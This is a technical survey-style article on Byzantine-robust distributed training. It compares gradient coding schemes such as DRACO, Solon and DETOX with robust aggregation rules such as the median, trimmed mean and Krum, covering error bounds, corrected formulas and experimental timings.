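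With a random f, the projection of any nonzero real error e is normally distributed with variance ‖e‖², the squared length of e. The projection is therefore exactly zero, which would hide the error, with probability 0. For a complex error, the same argument applies to its real or its imaginary part. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the repetition code's, which holds for certain. It also requires the server to draw f after the messages arrive, because an attacker who knows f can choose an error that projects to zero.

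Only the first and last steps handle whole gradients, and each takes work proportional to n × d. Finding the multipliers for the last step takes up to about n³ operations. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the decoder's running time linear in the amount of data received when d is at least on the order of n², which is only a million for 1,000 workers.

In tests with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, the cyclic code was somewhat slower than the repetition code. On ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, each worker took about 5.9 seconds per step to weight and add its gradients for the cyclic code, against 0.24 seconds to compute the plain sums for the repetition code. Decoding took 6.6 seconds for the cyclic code, against 7.7 for the repetition code's majority vote. The times for a whole step add up to about 75 seconds for the cyclic code and 68 for the repetition code. On two other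 image networks, VGG-19 and AlexNet, steps took about 30% longer with the cyclic code than with the repetition code.

### Relation to Reed–Solomon and BCH codes

The values of a low-degree polynomial at n different points form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of degree at most n − 2s − 1 agree at no more than n − 2s − 1 points, so their codewords differ in at least 2s + 1 positions. This distance is enough to correct s errors, and it meets the Singleton bound.

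When the points are the powers of ω, the code is also a BCH code. Like DRACO, the standard BCH decoder computes a syndrome, solves linear equations for a polynomial whose roots locate the errors, and finds those roots. It then computes the size of each error and subtracts it. DRACO skips this correction because the projected errors do not determine the error in each of the d entries. It discards s messages instead, which leaves n − s, and the server needs only n − 2s. Some schemes that encode the data instead of the gradients use the Berlekamp–Welch decoder, another method for Reed–Solomon codes.

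The more important difference is the arithmetic. Communications engineers use finite fields, number systems with a limited set of values in which every operation is exact, so they can tell for certain whether a syndrome value is zero. Gradients, however, are real numbers that a computer rounds.

### Corrections to the published formulas

Anyone who implements the decoder from the paper will run into misprints in its index conditions, which appear in both the preprint and the version Chen and colleagues published at ICML. The paper numbers workers from 1 to n but indexes the syndrome h and the decoded list t from 0.

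| Item | As printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | Aⱼₖ ≠ 0 implies Wⱼₖ = 0 | Aⱼₖ = 0 implies Wₖⱼ = 0 |
| Messages needed for the sum | n − (2s + 1) | n − 2s |
| Order of the syndrome | hₙ₋₂ₛ, hₙ₋₂ₛ₋₁, …, hₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₂ₛ, hₙ₋₂ₛ₊₁, …, hₙ₋₁ |
| Last row of the linear system | hₙ₋₂ₛ, hₙ₋ₛ₊₁, …, hₙ₋ₛ₊₁ | hₙ₋₂ₛ, hₙ₋₂ₛ₊₁, …, hₙ₋ₛ₋₁ |
| Worker j is Byzantine if | tⱼ₊₁ ≠ 0 | tⱼ₋₁ ≠ 0 |

The five-worker example confirms the error in the second row. The printed condition would let the server recover the sum from two messages, but P has three coefficients in this example, and two values cannot determine the leading coefficient. None of these errors affects the theorem, because the proofs hold with the corrected indices.

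Complex messages contain two real numbers per entry, which would double the traffic. To avoid this, each worker packs the first half of its gradient into the real parts and the second half into the imaginary parts, so that (2, 1, 4, 3) becomes (2 + 4i, 1 + 3i). In the paper, the server adds the real and imaginary parts after decoding. This is another error, because the server must place them end to end to get all d entries back.

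### Rounding and ill-conditioned equations

Ill-conditioned systems of equations magnify small errors in their inputs. Ou-azzou and colleagues give a formula for the effect on decoding. If the server multiplies message j by aⱼ, an inaccuracy εⱼ in that message adds aⱼεⱼ to the decoded gradient.

Equations built from powers of real numbers magnify errors especially badly. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2021), in *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-Off in Heterogeneous Gradient Coding*, note that the condition number of these equations, the usual measure of this magnification, grows exponentially with the size of the system. Points on the complex unit circle are a much better choice, because the full Fourier matrix does not magnify errors. But the decoder uses only some of the matrix's rows and columns, so some magnification remains.

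Rounding error can return through the encoding weights. The size of gₖ's weight at worker j is n divided by the product of the distances from j's point to the points of the other workers that compute gₖ. If those workers are neighbours on the circle, the distances are short and the weights are large. With 45 workers and s = 5, the largest weight is then about 1.2 million. 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven digits, so hardly more than one digit of the gradient would be accurate.

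Ordering the workers differently avoids this. The text of DRACO describes one run of gradients for each starting place on the circle, but its formula starts worker i's run at position (i − 1)r + 1. With 45 workers and r = 11, every run still occurs once, but the workers that share a gradient are now four places apart on the Fourier circle, and the largest weight drops below 5. The more obvious order, in which each run starts one place after the last, gives a code that is also correct in exact arithmetic but is far less accurate on a computer.

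Locating the Byzantine workers is also sensitive to noise. With one Byzantine worker, the server has to distinguish angles that are 360°/n apart, which is 72° for five workers but only 3.6° for 100. Rounding noise must not turn the ratio by more than half this spacing. For the ratio to reliably identify the right worker, the error has to be roughly 2n/π times as large as the noise in the syndrome, or about 64 times as large with 100 workers.

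Two Byzantine workers are harder to separate when their points are neighbours. The determinant of the two equations for the recurrence has the squared distance between their points as a factor, and a small determinant means that noise has a large effect on the solution. For neighbouring points, the squared distance falls from 0.38 with 10 workers to 0.004 with 100. An attacker who can choose which machines to take over would therefore prefer neighbours. The server can make neighbours harder to target by shuffling the workers' positions at every step.

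Noise also keeps the syndrome from being exactly zero when every worker is honest. The server therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a value as zero, and it should apply the threshold before solving any equations. Otherwise, on a step without false messages, it would compute a meaningless recurrence from noise. With fewer than s Byzantine workers, noise makes the equations nearly singular rather than exactly singular, so the server should first estimate the number of errors.

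With a threshold τ, the guarantee no longer holds with probability 1. The chance that the projection of an error e falls below τ is on the order of τ/‖e‖, which is negligible for a large error but not for one slightly above the noise. An attacker can send errors of that size, and the decoder may then keep the false message or identify an honest worker as Byzantine. The practical guarantee is therefore approximate, as it is for a majority vote that accepts close answers. The cyclic code still handles rounding better than an exact vote, because small differences between honest machines produce only a small syndrome, whereas in an exact vote they can leave the server without a winner.

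Compression causes a larger disturbance. If workers send only the largest entries of their messages, even honest messages no longer fit a low-degree polynomial, and the server can't distinguish compression errors from attacks. Ou-azzou and colleagues tested compression without Byzantine workers, and a Reed–Solomon code was one of the codes that diverged.

### Solon and shorter messages

Extra copies of each gradient are another way to reduce traffic. Ye and Abbe (2018) developed this method for stragglers in *Communication-Computation Efficient Gradient Coding*. They divide the d entries of the gradient into m equal pieces, and each worker sends a mixture of pieces that has only d/m entries. In their experiments, this cut the running time by 32% compared with uncoded training and by 23% compared with the original gradient codes of Tandon and colleagues, with the same accuracy on new data.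 *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (2026) states that tolerating t stragglers with messages of length d/m takes t + m copies.

Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali extended the result to Byzantine workers. They proved that if every gradient has at least r copies, and the server must tolerate s Byzantine workers and t stragglers, the shortest possible message has

d / (r − 2s − t)

entries. The proof covers all codes in which workers send linear combinations of their gradients. It first sets aside the t workers that may be missing and 2s more that an attacker could use to make two different gradients look alike, as in the proof of the 2s + 1 bound. The remaining r − 2s − t messages must contain all d entries of the gradient between them.

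Without stragglers, messages are full length with 2s + 1 copies, half as long with 2s + 2, and a third as long with 2s + 3, so the first extra copy shortens them the most. In DRACO's test on ResNet-152, the cyclic code used 11 copies. Computing them took 23 seconds, and communication took another 39. A twelfth copy would have added about two seconds of computing and saved up to 20 seconds of communication. The saving would be smaller if the 39 seconds include sending the model to the workers, which the code does not shorten.

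Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali generalize the polynomial behind the cyclic code. The coefficients of their polynomial f(x) are vectors of length d/m, where m = r − 2s − t. Worker j sends the value of f at its own point, which depends only on the gradients that worker j computes. The values of f at m additional points, which belong to no worker, are the m pieces of the true gradient. The server corrects the false messages with a Reed–Solomon decoder, reconstructs f and evaluates it at those m points to recover the pieces.

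The scheme works for any assignment of data, including one that gives fast machines more work. The gradient with the fewest copies determines the message length, so extra copies of the other gradients are wasted. If some gradients have too few copies to be safe, the server can still recover the sum of the others. The paper uses real points and therefore has the full conditioning problem. To reduce it, the paper interpolates with ratios of polynomials, which magnify errors by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. That version gives an approximate gradient and handles stragglers but not Byzantine workers.

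*Solon* (2021), which appeared seven months later, built a training system that trades extra computation for less communication. It proves a trade-off among the computational load, the amount of communication and the number of Byzantine workers, and its algorithm achieves the best possible balance. The method combines coding theory with sparse recovery, which reconstructs a list of numbers that are mostly zero. *Solon* reached the same accuracy 80% faster than DRACO and more than 10 times faster than Bulyan, a robust aggregation rule that needs no repeated work. Training with *Solon* still converged under specially designed attacks that defeated Bulyan and Signum, a method in which workers send only the signs of their gradient entries.

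Later work considers larger networks, where a single server cannot receive messages from every worker directly. Gholami, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-off in Hierarchical Gradient Coding*, place relays between the workers and the server and allow both relays and workers to be slow or Byzantine. Because the relays process the messages before passing them on, the code can achieve the shortest possible messages both from workers to relays and from relays to the server. Much less is known about combining short messages with approximate recovery. Even for stragglers alone, *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* calls designing such codes largely an open problem.

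## Median and trimmed mean compared with exact decoding

A server can also assign each partial gradient to a single worker and replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. These robust aggregation rules require much less computation than a code does, because workers don't repeat each other's computations. However, the server gets only an approximate gradient.

### How the rules work

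The server receives n vectors with d entries each, up to s of them false, and applies one of these rules:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values in each entry separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the s largest and the s smallest values in each entry and averages the remaining n − 2s.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all n messages. No formula gives it directly, so the server approximates it by repeated weighted averaging.

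Krum, another common rule, returns a single message unchanged. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) defines this message as the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − s − 2 nearest neighbours.

Suppose five workers should send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 for one entry of the gradient, so the true mean is 4. The last worker is Byzantine and sends −100 instead, which makes the plain average −18. The median of −100, 0, 0, 0 and 10 is 0. The trimmed mean drops −100 and 10 and also gives 0, as do the geometric median and Krum. All four rules limit the error, but none gives 4. A cyclic code with r = 3 does, because two other workers have also computed the fifth gradient.

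The rules miss the true mean for two reasons. The trimmed mean discards an honest 10 along with the −100. Even a filter that removed only the −100 would give 2.5, the mean of the four honest values, because the fifth worker's true gradient is lost. Research on robust rules therefore targets the honest workers' average, which is close to the true mean when all workers have similar data.

### Error rates when all workers have similar data

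Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy the median and the trimmed mean give up in the most favourable case. Each worker has N training examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is at most on the order of

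- s/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median
- s/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean.

The term 1/√(nN) is sampling error, which remains even if every worker is honest. The first term is the error that Byzantine workers add. With 100 workers and 10,000 examples each, sampling error is about 0.001 and each Byzantine worker adds about 0.0001, so ten of them together add as much error as sampling does. In general, the Byzantine term is larger once s exceeds √n. Adding workers doesn't shrink it if the Byzantine share stays the same. The median's extra term, 1/N, matters when each worker has few examples.

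Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate in this setting, where each example sits on one machine. A code avoids this limit by placing each example on several machines. It reproduces the result of a run on all nN examples with no Byzantine workers, so only the sampling error remains.

These distances apply to strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the same expressions bound the size of the gradient at the best point training reaches. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs an upper limit for s. Its proof also makes a stronger assumption about the data, that extreme gradient values become exponentially rare, while the median's proof only requires the gradients' variance and skewness to be bounded.

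The guarantees weaken as the number of parameters, d, grows. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the rates of Yin and colleagues can be worse than the theoretical optimum by a factor of √d, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. This is the worst case, and practical results can be much better. In one test, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits while 5% of the workers used false labels (9 for 0, 8 for 1 and so on). Accuracy was 76.8% with the plain average and 87.2% with the median, compared with 88.0% without an attack.

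When gradients are skewed, a median can fail even with no Byzantine workers. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example of a distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26. Adding workers doesn't close this gap, because the sample median converges to 1.26. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with 16 workers that each used one image per step, so most gradients in a step came from the two most common digits. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only those two digits, which made up 75% of the data.

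### A common measure of robustness

Many of the early proofs applied to one rule and one set of assumptions. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that allows a direct comparison. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and every choice S of n − s of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the vectors in S)

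where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The condition covers every S because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. The squared error is thus at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients. If the honest gradients are identical, their spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that gradient.

No rule can have a κ below s/(n − 2s), and the five-worker example shows why. Suppose the last worker sends 0 instead of −100, so the server receives 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. If the 10 is false, the honest values are all 0 and the rule must return 0. But if one of the zeros is false, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 10, which have a mean of 2.5 and an average squared deviation of 18.75. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 6.25. This is a third of 18.75, and s/(n − 2s) is also a third when n = 5 and s = 1.

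*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists the coefficients of several older rules. The newest rule in the table below, from Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx's *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), is a version of the Huber estimator, which shortens distant vectors instead of removing them. The last two columns show the formulas' values for a cluster of 45 workers.

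| Rule | Proven κ | 1 of 45 Byzantine | 5 of 45 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + s/(n − 2s)) | 6.14 | 6.86 |
| Median, geometric median | 4(1 + s/(n − 2s))² | 4.19 | 5.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 6s/(n − 2s) × (1 + s/(n − 2s)) | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Huber-type rule | 2s/(n − 3s) | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Limit for any rule | s/(n − 2s) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

(Gaucher and colleagues print 6s instead of s inside the brackets for Krum and the trimmed mean, probably by mistake, since the other two papers agree on s.)

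The coefficients for Krum and the medians stay at 4 or above even when s is close to zero, which fits the finding that medians can err without an attacker. The trimmed mean and the Huber-type rule become exact as s goes to zero. The Huber-type rule has the better coefficient, but its formula holds only if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, while the trimmed mean and the median tolerate any number below half. Bulyan, the rule that *Solon* outpaced, needs at least 4s + 3 workers.

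### The error floor from data heterogeneity

Honest gradients differ partly because the workers' data differ. Let G² be an upper limit on their average squared distance from the honest average. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a rule of coefficient κ reaches a point where the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most

4κG² + C/T

where T is the number of steps and C depends on the loss function and the starting point. Longer training removes the second term but not the first. They also show that this is not just a weakness of the known rules. If each worker has its own data, every method leaves an error on the order of (s/n)G² in the worst case.

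A fixed limit G² on the spread of honest gradients is often unrealistic. For example, if two honest workers fit a single parameter θ by least squares, and one has a gradient of θ and the other a gradient of 0, their average squared deviation from the mean is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows the spread to grow with the honest average gradient, up to G² + B² times its squared length. The example satisfies this bound with G = 0 and B = 1.

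With this more realistic assumption, the largest share of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate drops from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), which is a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. Below this limit, the remaining loss above the minimum is, in the worst case, at least

(1/8μ) × sG² / (n − (2 + B²)s)

where μ measures how strongly the loss curves. The proof resembles the one for the 2s + 1 bound. The server sees the same n loss functions in two situations, one in which the first s workers are Byzantine and one in which the last s are. The best parameters differ between the two, so any answer is wrong in at least one of them.

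Whether convergence is guaranteed also depends on the size of κ. For strongly convex losses, Gaucher and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a robust rule converges to within a bounded error if κB² is below 1. With B = 1 and five Byzantine workers among 45, the Huber-type rule easily meets this condition, the trimmed mean barely meets it, and the median does not.

Liu explains that minimizing the honest workers' average loss exactly is impossible in general, but becomes possible if their loss functions overlap enough. A code creates this overlap by giving the same data to several workers.

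However, the floor is a weaker argument for codes than it seems, because a server that can assign data to workers, as a code requires, can also shuffle the data first. Every worker then gets a similar mixture, and G becomes small. Heterogeneity is hardest to avoid when clients hold private data, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that coding schemes do not apply there. When the server controls the data, the random choice of examples at each step is the more important source of spread.

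### False gradients inside the honest spread

An attacker who knows the rule has no reason to send −100. For the trimmed mean, *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that any false value that survives the trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. A false value above all the honest ones would be among the s largest, so the server would drop it. To get a false value past the trimming, an attacker therefore has to keep it inside the honest range.

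In the attack called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients in each entry, then all send the mean shifted by a modest fraction of the standard deviation. Many honest workers send values further from the mean than that, so a rule that removed the attackers' messages would have to remove honest ones first.

Decoding is not affected because it does not depend on how plausible a value looks. If two honest workers in a group of three send 7 and the Byzantine worker sends 7.1, the vote returns 7, even if the gradients of other groups range from −50 to 50. The attacker can change the result only within the tolerance that the server allows for rounding, which is normally far smaller than the differences between gradients from different examples.

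Small shifts matter because they add up over many steps. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores each worker's history leaves an error of at least the order of (s/n)σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance in an honest worker's gradient caused by the random choice of examples. This bound applies to the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan, even if all workers draw from the same data and however long training runs.

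Their remedy is momentum on the workers. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, worker i sends a running average

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Random differences between honest workers partly cancel, while a shift that an attacker repeats at every step does not. The honest messages move closer together, and the attacker has to reduce the shift to stay hidden. With a suitable rule, and with β closer to 1 for longer runs, the average squared gradient now falls to zero in proportion to

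σ√((1 + s)/(nT))

Centred clipping starts from the previous step's result, moves any message further than a set distance from it back to that distance, and then averages the messages. In tests with 25 workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, momentum improved nearly every rule against four attacks, and centred clipping with momentum usually did best.

Momentum does not help with heterogeneous data, because a worker with unusual data differs from the others in the same direction at every step, much like an attacker. Allouah and colleagues' proof for training with momentum still contains a term proportional to κG². Momentum also requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout training. If the attacker can control different workers at each step, the lower bound for methods without memory applies to all methods that compute each gradient once. A code is unaffected by such changes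 because it decodes each step separately.

### Mixing neighbours, and the newest rules

*Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing to reduce the effect of heterogeneity. Before applying a rule, the server replaces every message with the average of the n − s messages closest to it, including itself. In the five-worker example, the four messages closest to each 0 are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so each 0 becomes their average, 2.5. The 10 also becomes 2.5, and the −100 becomes −25. The median and the trimmed mean of the mixed values are both 2.5, which is the honest mean. But if the attacker sends 0 instead of −100, four of the mixed values are 0 and the median is 0 again. Mixing helps a rule use more of the honest messages, but it can't bring the error below the floor.

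If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8s/(n − s) × (κ + 1)

For the median with one Byzantine worker among 45, this lowers the guarantee from 4.19 to 0.94. With five, the guarantee is 6.22, worse than the 5.22 for the median alone. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) states that s/n must be below κ/(8 + 9κ) for the guarantee to improve. That fraction is always less than 1/9, so the proof does not establish a benefit when a ninth or more of the workers are Byzantine.

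In practice, mixing helps well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, on data that differed strongly from worker to worker. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
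| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Each rule did well against some of the attacks, so a test with only one or two attacks can be very misleading. Even after mixing, the best rule was 19 percentage points below the run without an attack. Exact decoding would have closed that gap by definition, but it would have required r = 9, with each worker computing gradients on more than half of the data.

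Mixing is still a standard step. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies it before the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median. The main drawback of mixing is that the server must compare all pairs of messages to find the neighbours, which takes time proportional to n²d.

The Huber-type rule of Gaucher and colleagues avoids these comparisons. It repeats a short cycle:

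1. The server measures the distance from its current estimate to every message.
2. It takes the 2s-th largest distance as a threshold.
3. It shortens every difference that exceeds the threshold to that length.
4. It adds up the differences, divides by n − s, and moves the estimate by the result.

This rule is close to centred clipping, but the server no longer needs a guessed threshold. In the older proof, that threshold depended on the unknown variance of the honest gradients. Gaucher and colleagues believe their rule has the smallest proven κ so far. A smaller κ improves the worst case but not necessarily every case. In the five-worker example, an estimate that starts at 2.5 moves to 0.63, then 0.16, and ends at 0, like the median. Gaucher and colleagues also found a form of mixing whose guarantee has a factor of 4 instead of 8.

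Some new methods drop the requirement of an honest majority. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes Bant, in which the server keeps a small trusted data set. The server gives more weight to workers whose updates lower the loss on this data, and it carries the weights over from step to step. Bant needs only one reliable worker. In a test on heart recordings where 60% of the workers trained on false labels, it scored 0.956 out of 1, while two other methods scored 0.262 and 0.014. No exact code can tolerate that many faulty workers if the workers do all the computing, because it needs an honest majority. But Bant's protection is limited by the quality of the trusted data, and an attack that does not raise the loss on that data can get through. The validator in the *Covenant-72B* run had a similar weakness.

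### DRACO's experiments

In 2018, Chen and colleagues compared both of their codes with the geometric median and the plain average. They used 45 workers on Amazon's cloud and made one, three or five of them Byzantine, choosing different ones at random at each step. In the reversed-gradient attack, a Byzantine worker sent its correct gradient multiplied by −100. In the constant attack, it sent −100 in every entry. The models were small, with 154,000 to 11 million parameters.

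The repetition code reached the same accuracy 2.2 to 6.1 times as fast as the geometric median on handwritten digits and 5.4 to 19 times as fast on film reviews. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.6 to 5.5 times as fast for accuracies up to 88%. Both codes reached 90% on CIFAR-10, but the geometric median never did.

They also measured single steps on larger networks with five Byzantine workers. These are the times in seconds for ResNet-152 under the constant attack:

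| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |
| Repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |

Almost all of the code's advantage comes from the 212 seconds that the server needed for the geometric median, which was the only robust rule in the comparison and is slow to compute. The coordinate-wise median takes time proportional to nd, and the trimmed mean takes time proportional to nd log n. If a server could compute either of them in about the time it needed for the repetition code's vote, a step would take around 49 seconds, less than with the code. The software probably also contributed to the 212 seconds, since Allouah and colleagues cite a method that approximates the geometric median to a precision of ε in time proportional to nd + d/ε². The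 reported speedups therefore don't show that codes are faster than robust rules in general.

The communication times are also hard to interpret. Workers send messages of the same length for the plain average and the geometric median, yet the measured times differ by almost 12 seconds. Differences of that size between methods may be due to the network.

The attacks, by contrast, favored the geometric median, because a gradient 100 times too long is easy to recognize as an outlier. A subtler attack would have lowered the median's accuracy further without changing the codes' result.

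Finally, the machines had ordinary processors and no GPUs, and spent more time communicating than computing. In another test with 15 workers, total training time hardly rose as the number of Byzantine workers went from one to seven, even though each worker then computed 15 gradients instead of three. In a modern cluster with fast links between GPUs, computing takes up more of each step, so the repeated work would slow training much more noticeably. A trimmed mean is a more demanding baseline for DRACO, and *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) has since compared the two.

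### Choosing between a rule and a code

| | Robust aggregation rules | Exact codes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Honest gradients are similar to one another | The server assigns the data, and honest copies agree up to rounding |
| Byzantine workers tolerated | Fewer than n/2, or n/(2 + B²) if data differ; fewer for some rules | Up to (r − 1)/2, and always fewer than n/2 |
| Gradients per worker | 1 | At least 2s + 1 |
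| Server's work | nd for the median, nd log n for the trimmed mean, n²d for Krum or mixing | About nd |
| Error left over | On the order of (s/n)G² at best, plus the effect of random sampling unless momentum removes it | None in exact arithmetic |

The choice between exact decoding and a median or trimmed mean depends mostly on the number of Byzantine workers. With one Byzantine worker among 45, a code triples the computation and gives the server the exact gradient. With ten among 100, it would multiply the computation by 21, which few operators would accept when a trimmed mean adds no computation for the workers.

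Even for small s, a fair comparison gives both methods the same computing budget. A code that tolerates five Byzantine workers has every worker compute 11 partial gradients. With a robust rule, the same workers could compute gradients on 11 times as many different examples. If the data are well shuffled, this cuts the variance of the honest gradients to an eleventh, which also lowers the bound on the rule's squared error. That small error may be acceptable for many training jobs. A code is easier to justify when an attacker has many steps in which to exploit a small bias, or when the operator needs the same model that an honest run would have produced. Schemes such as DETOX combine the two approaches by voting within small groups and then applying a robust rule to the results.

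## Votes in small groups and their probability of error

An exact majority vote needs groups of 2s + 1 workers only because all s Byzantine workers might be in the same group. If the server forms the groups at random, this is very unlikely, and much smaller groups usually give the right answer. Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, accept that a few votes will go wrong and use a robust aggregation rule to limit the damage. Their scheme has four steps:

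1. Before training starts, the server divides the n workers at random into n/r groups of r workers, where r is odd.
2. At each training step, all workers in a group compute the average gradient on the same examples, and the server takes a majority vote. If no vector has a majority, the server uses a vector of zeros.
3. The server sorts the n/r winning vectors at random into k clusters and averages each cluster.
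4. It combines the k averages with a robust rule, such as the median or the trimmed mean.

The averaging in the third step evens out random differences between honest vectors. It also reduces the server's work from the order of n²d to nd + k²d, because slow rules such as Krum then compare only k vectors. But a single false vote spoils its whole cluster, so there must be many more clusters than false votes.

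### How many votes go wrong

To win the vote in a group of r workers, the attacker needs (r + 1)/2 of them. Let ε = s/n be the share of Byzantine workers. If each member of a group is Byzantine with probability ε, independently of the others, the vote in a group of three is false with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

which is 2.8% for ε = 0.1. Larger groups have similar formulas with more terms. Multiplying by the number of groups gives the expected number of false votes. For 105 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, the results are:

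| r | Groups | Chance that a given vote is false | Expected false votes | Same, with exactly 10 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 2.8% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.86% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.27% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The last column is slightly lower because each Byzantine worker placed in a group leaves fewer Byzantine workers for the remaining places. An exact code for ten Byzantine workers needs r = 21. With r = 7, a third of that work, at least 98% of random arrangements produce no false vote. But *DETOX* keeps the same groups throughout training, so in an unlucky arrangement the attacker controls a vote at every step. If the server drew new groups at each step, about one step in 50 would contain a false vote, and a median can handle an occasional false vote more easily than a permanent one.

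Rajput and colleagues prove that for r ≥ 5, n ≥ 2r and ε < 1/40, the expected number of false votes is at most

(2s/r) × (40ε(1 − ε))^((r − 1)/2)

This falls exponentially as r grows, while the number of groups falls only in proportion to 1/r. The constant 40 makes the bound very loose. With 10% Byzantine workers, the expression in brackets is 3.6 and the bound rises with r, although the true number falls by a factor of four or more for every two extra copies. A separate bound for r = 3, s(4ε − 2ε²)/3, gives 1.21 for ten Byzantine workers among 105.

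An average can hide bad cases, so they also prove a high-probability result. If ε is at most 1/80 and r is at least 3 + 2 log₂(s), then with probability at least 1 − δ there are no more than

1 + 2 log₂(1/δ)

false votes, for any δ below 1/2. Groups whose size grows with the logarithm of s are therefore enough to keep the number of false votes constant.

This corollary is of little use at ordinary cluster sizes. With 105 workers it covers only s = 1, and one Byzantine worker can't win a vote among three anyway. At 99% certainty, the corollary limits false votes to 14. But s Byzantine workers can never win more than 2s/(r + 1) votes under any grouping, and with the required r this is also 14 or fewer until s reaches 150. Because the corollary allows only one Byzantine worker in 80, it adds nothing at that level of certainty for clusters of fewer than 12,000 workers. The direct calculation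 in the table is much more informative.

### The error in the final gradient

The false votes that remain still affect the result, and the robust rule adds an error of its own. To bound the total, Rajput and colleagues assume that the gradients of single examples vary around the true gradient with variance σ², and that each step uses b different examples. Under the conditions of the corollary, with the geometric median as the robust rule and k = 128 ln(1/δ) clusters, the distance between the server's result and the true gradient is at most

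cσ√(ln(1/δ)/b)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where c is a constant. For the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, ln(d/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in both places.

Random sampling alone causes an error on the order of σ/√b, so the bound is close to the best possible. It also does not grow with the share of Byzantine workers. Without the votes, the known bounds for the median get worse as the cluster grows.

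The number of clusters is again a problem. For δ = 0.01, the geometric median needs 589 clusters, and the coordinate-wise median needs about 2,700 for a network with 11 million parameters. Each cluster contains at least one vote, and each vote takes r workers. Rajput and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated averaging task with 220,000 workers, about 9% of them Byzantine, in groups of 11. Voting reduced the error of both medians, but few real systems have nearly that many workers.

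### Tests with 45 workers

The real training runs used 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, in 15 groups of three. The Byzantine workers used the attack from "A Little Is Enough", which makes small, coordinated shifts. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several messages instead of choosing one.

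| Rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, after votes | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, after votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

(The text of the paper credits Bulyan with a rise from 11% to 60% on CIFAR-100, but 60% is the median's result.)

Much of this large gain arises because Byzantine workers win few votes in small groups. Five Byzantine workers placed at random among 15 groups of three win 0.43 votes on average, and in 60% of arrangements they win none. In those cases the votes remove the attack before the robust rule is applied, and a plain average of the winning gradients would give the exact gradient. The comparison also favours voting because workers in the voting runs computed three times as many gradients, although every run used the same number of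 different examples per step.

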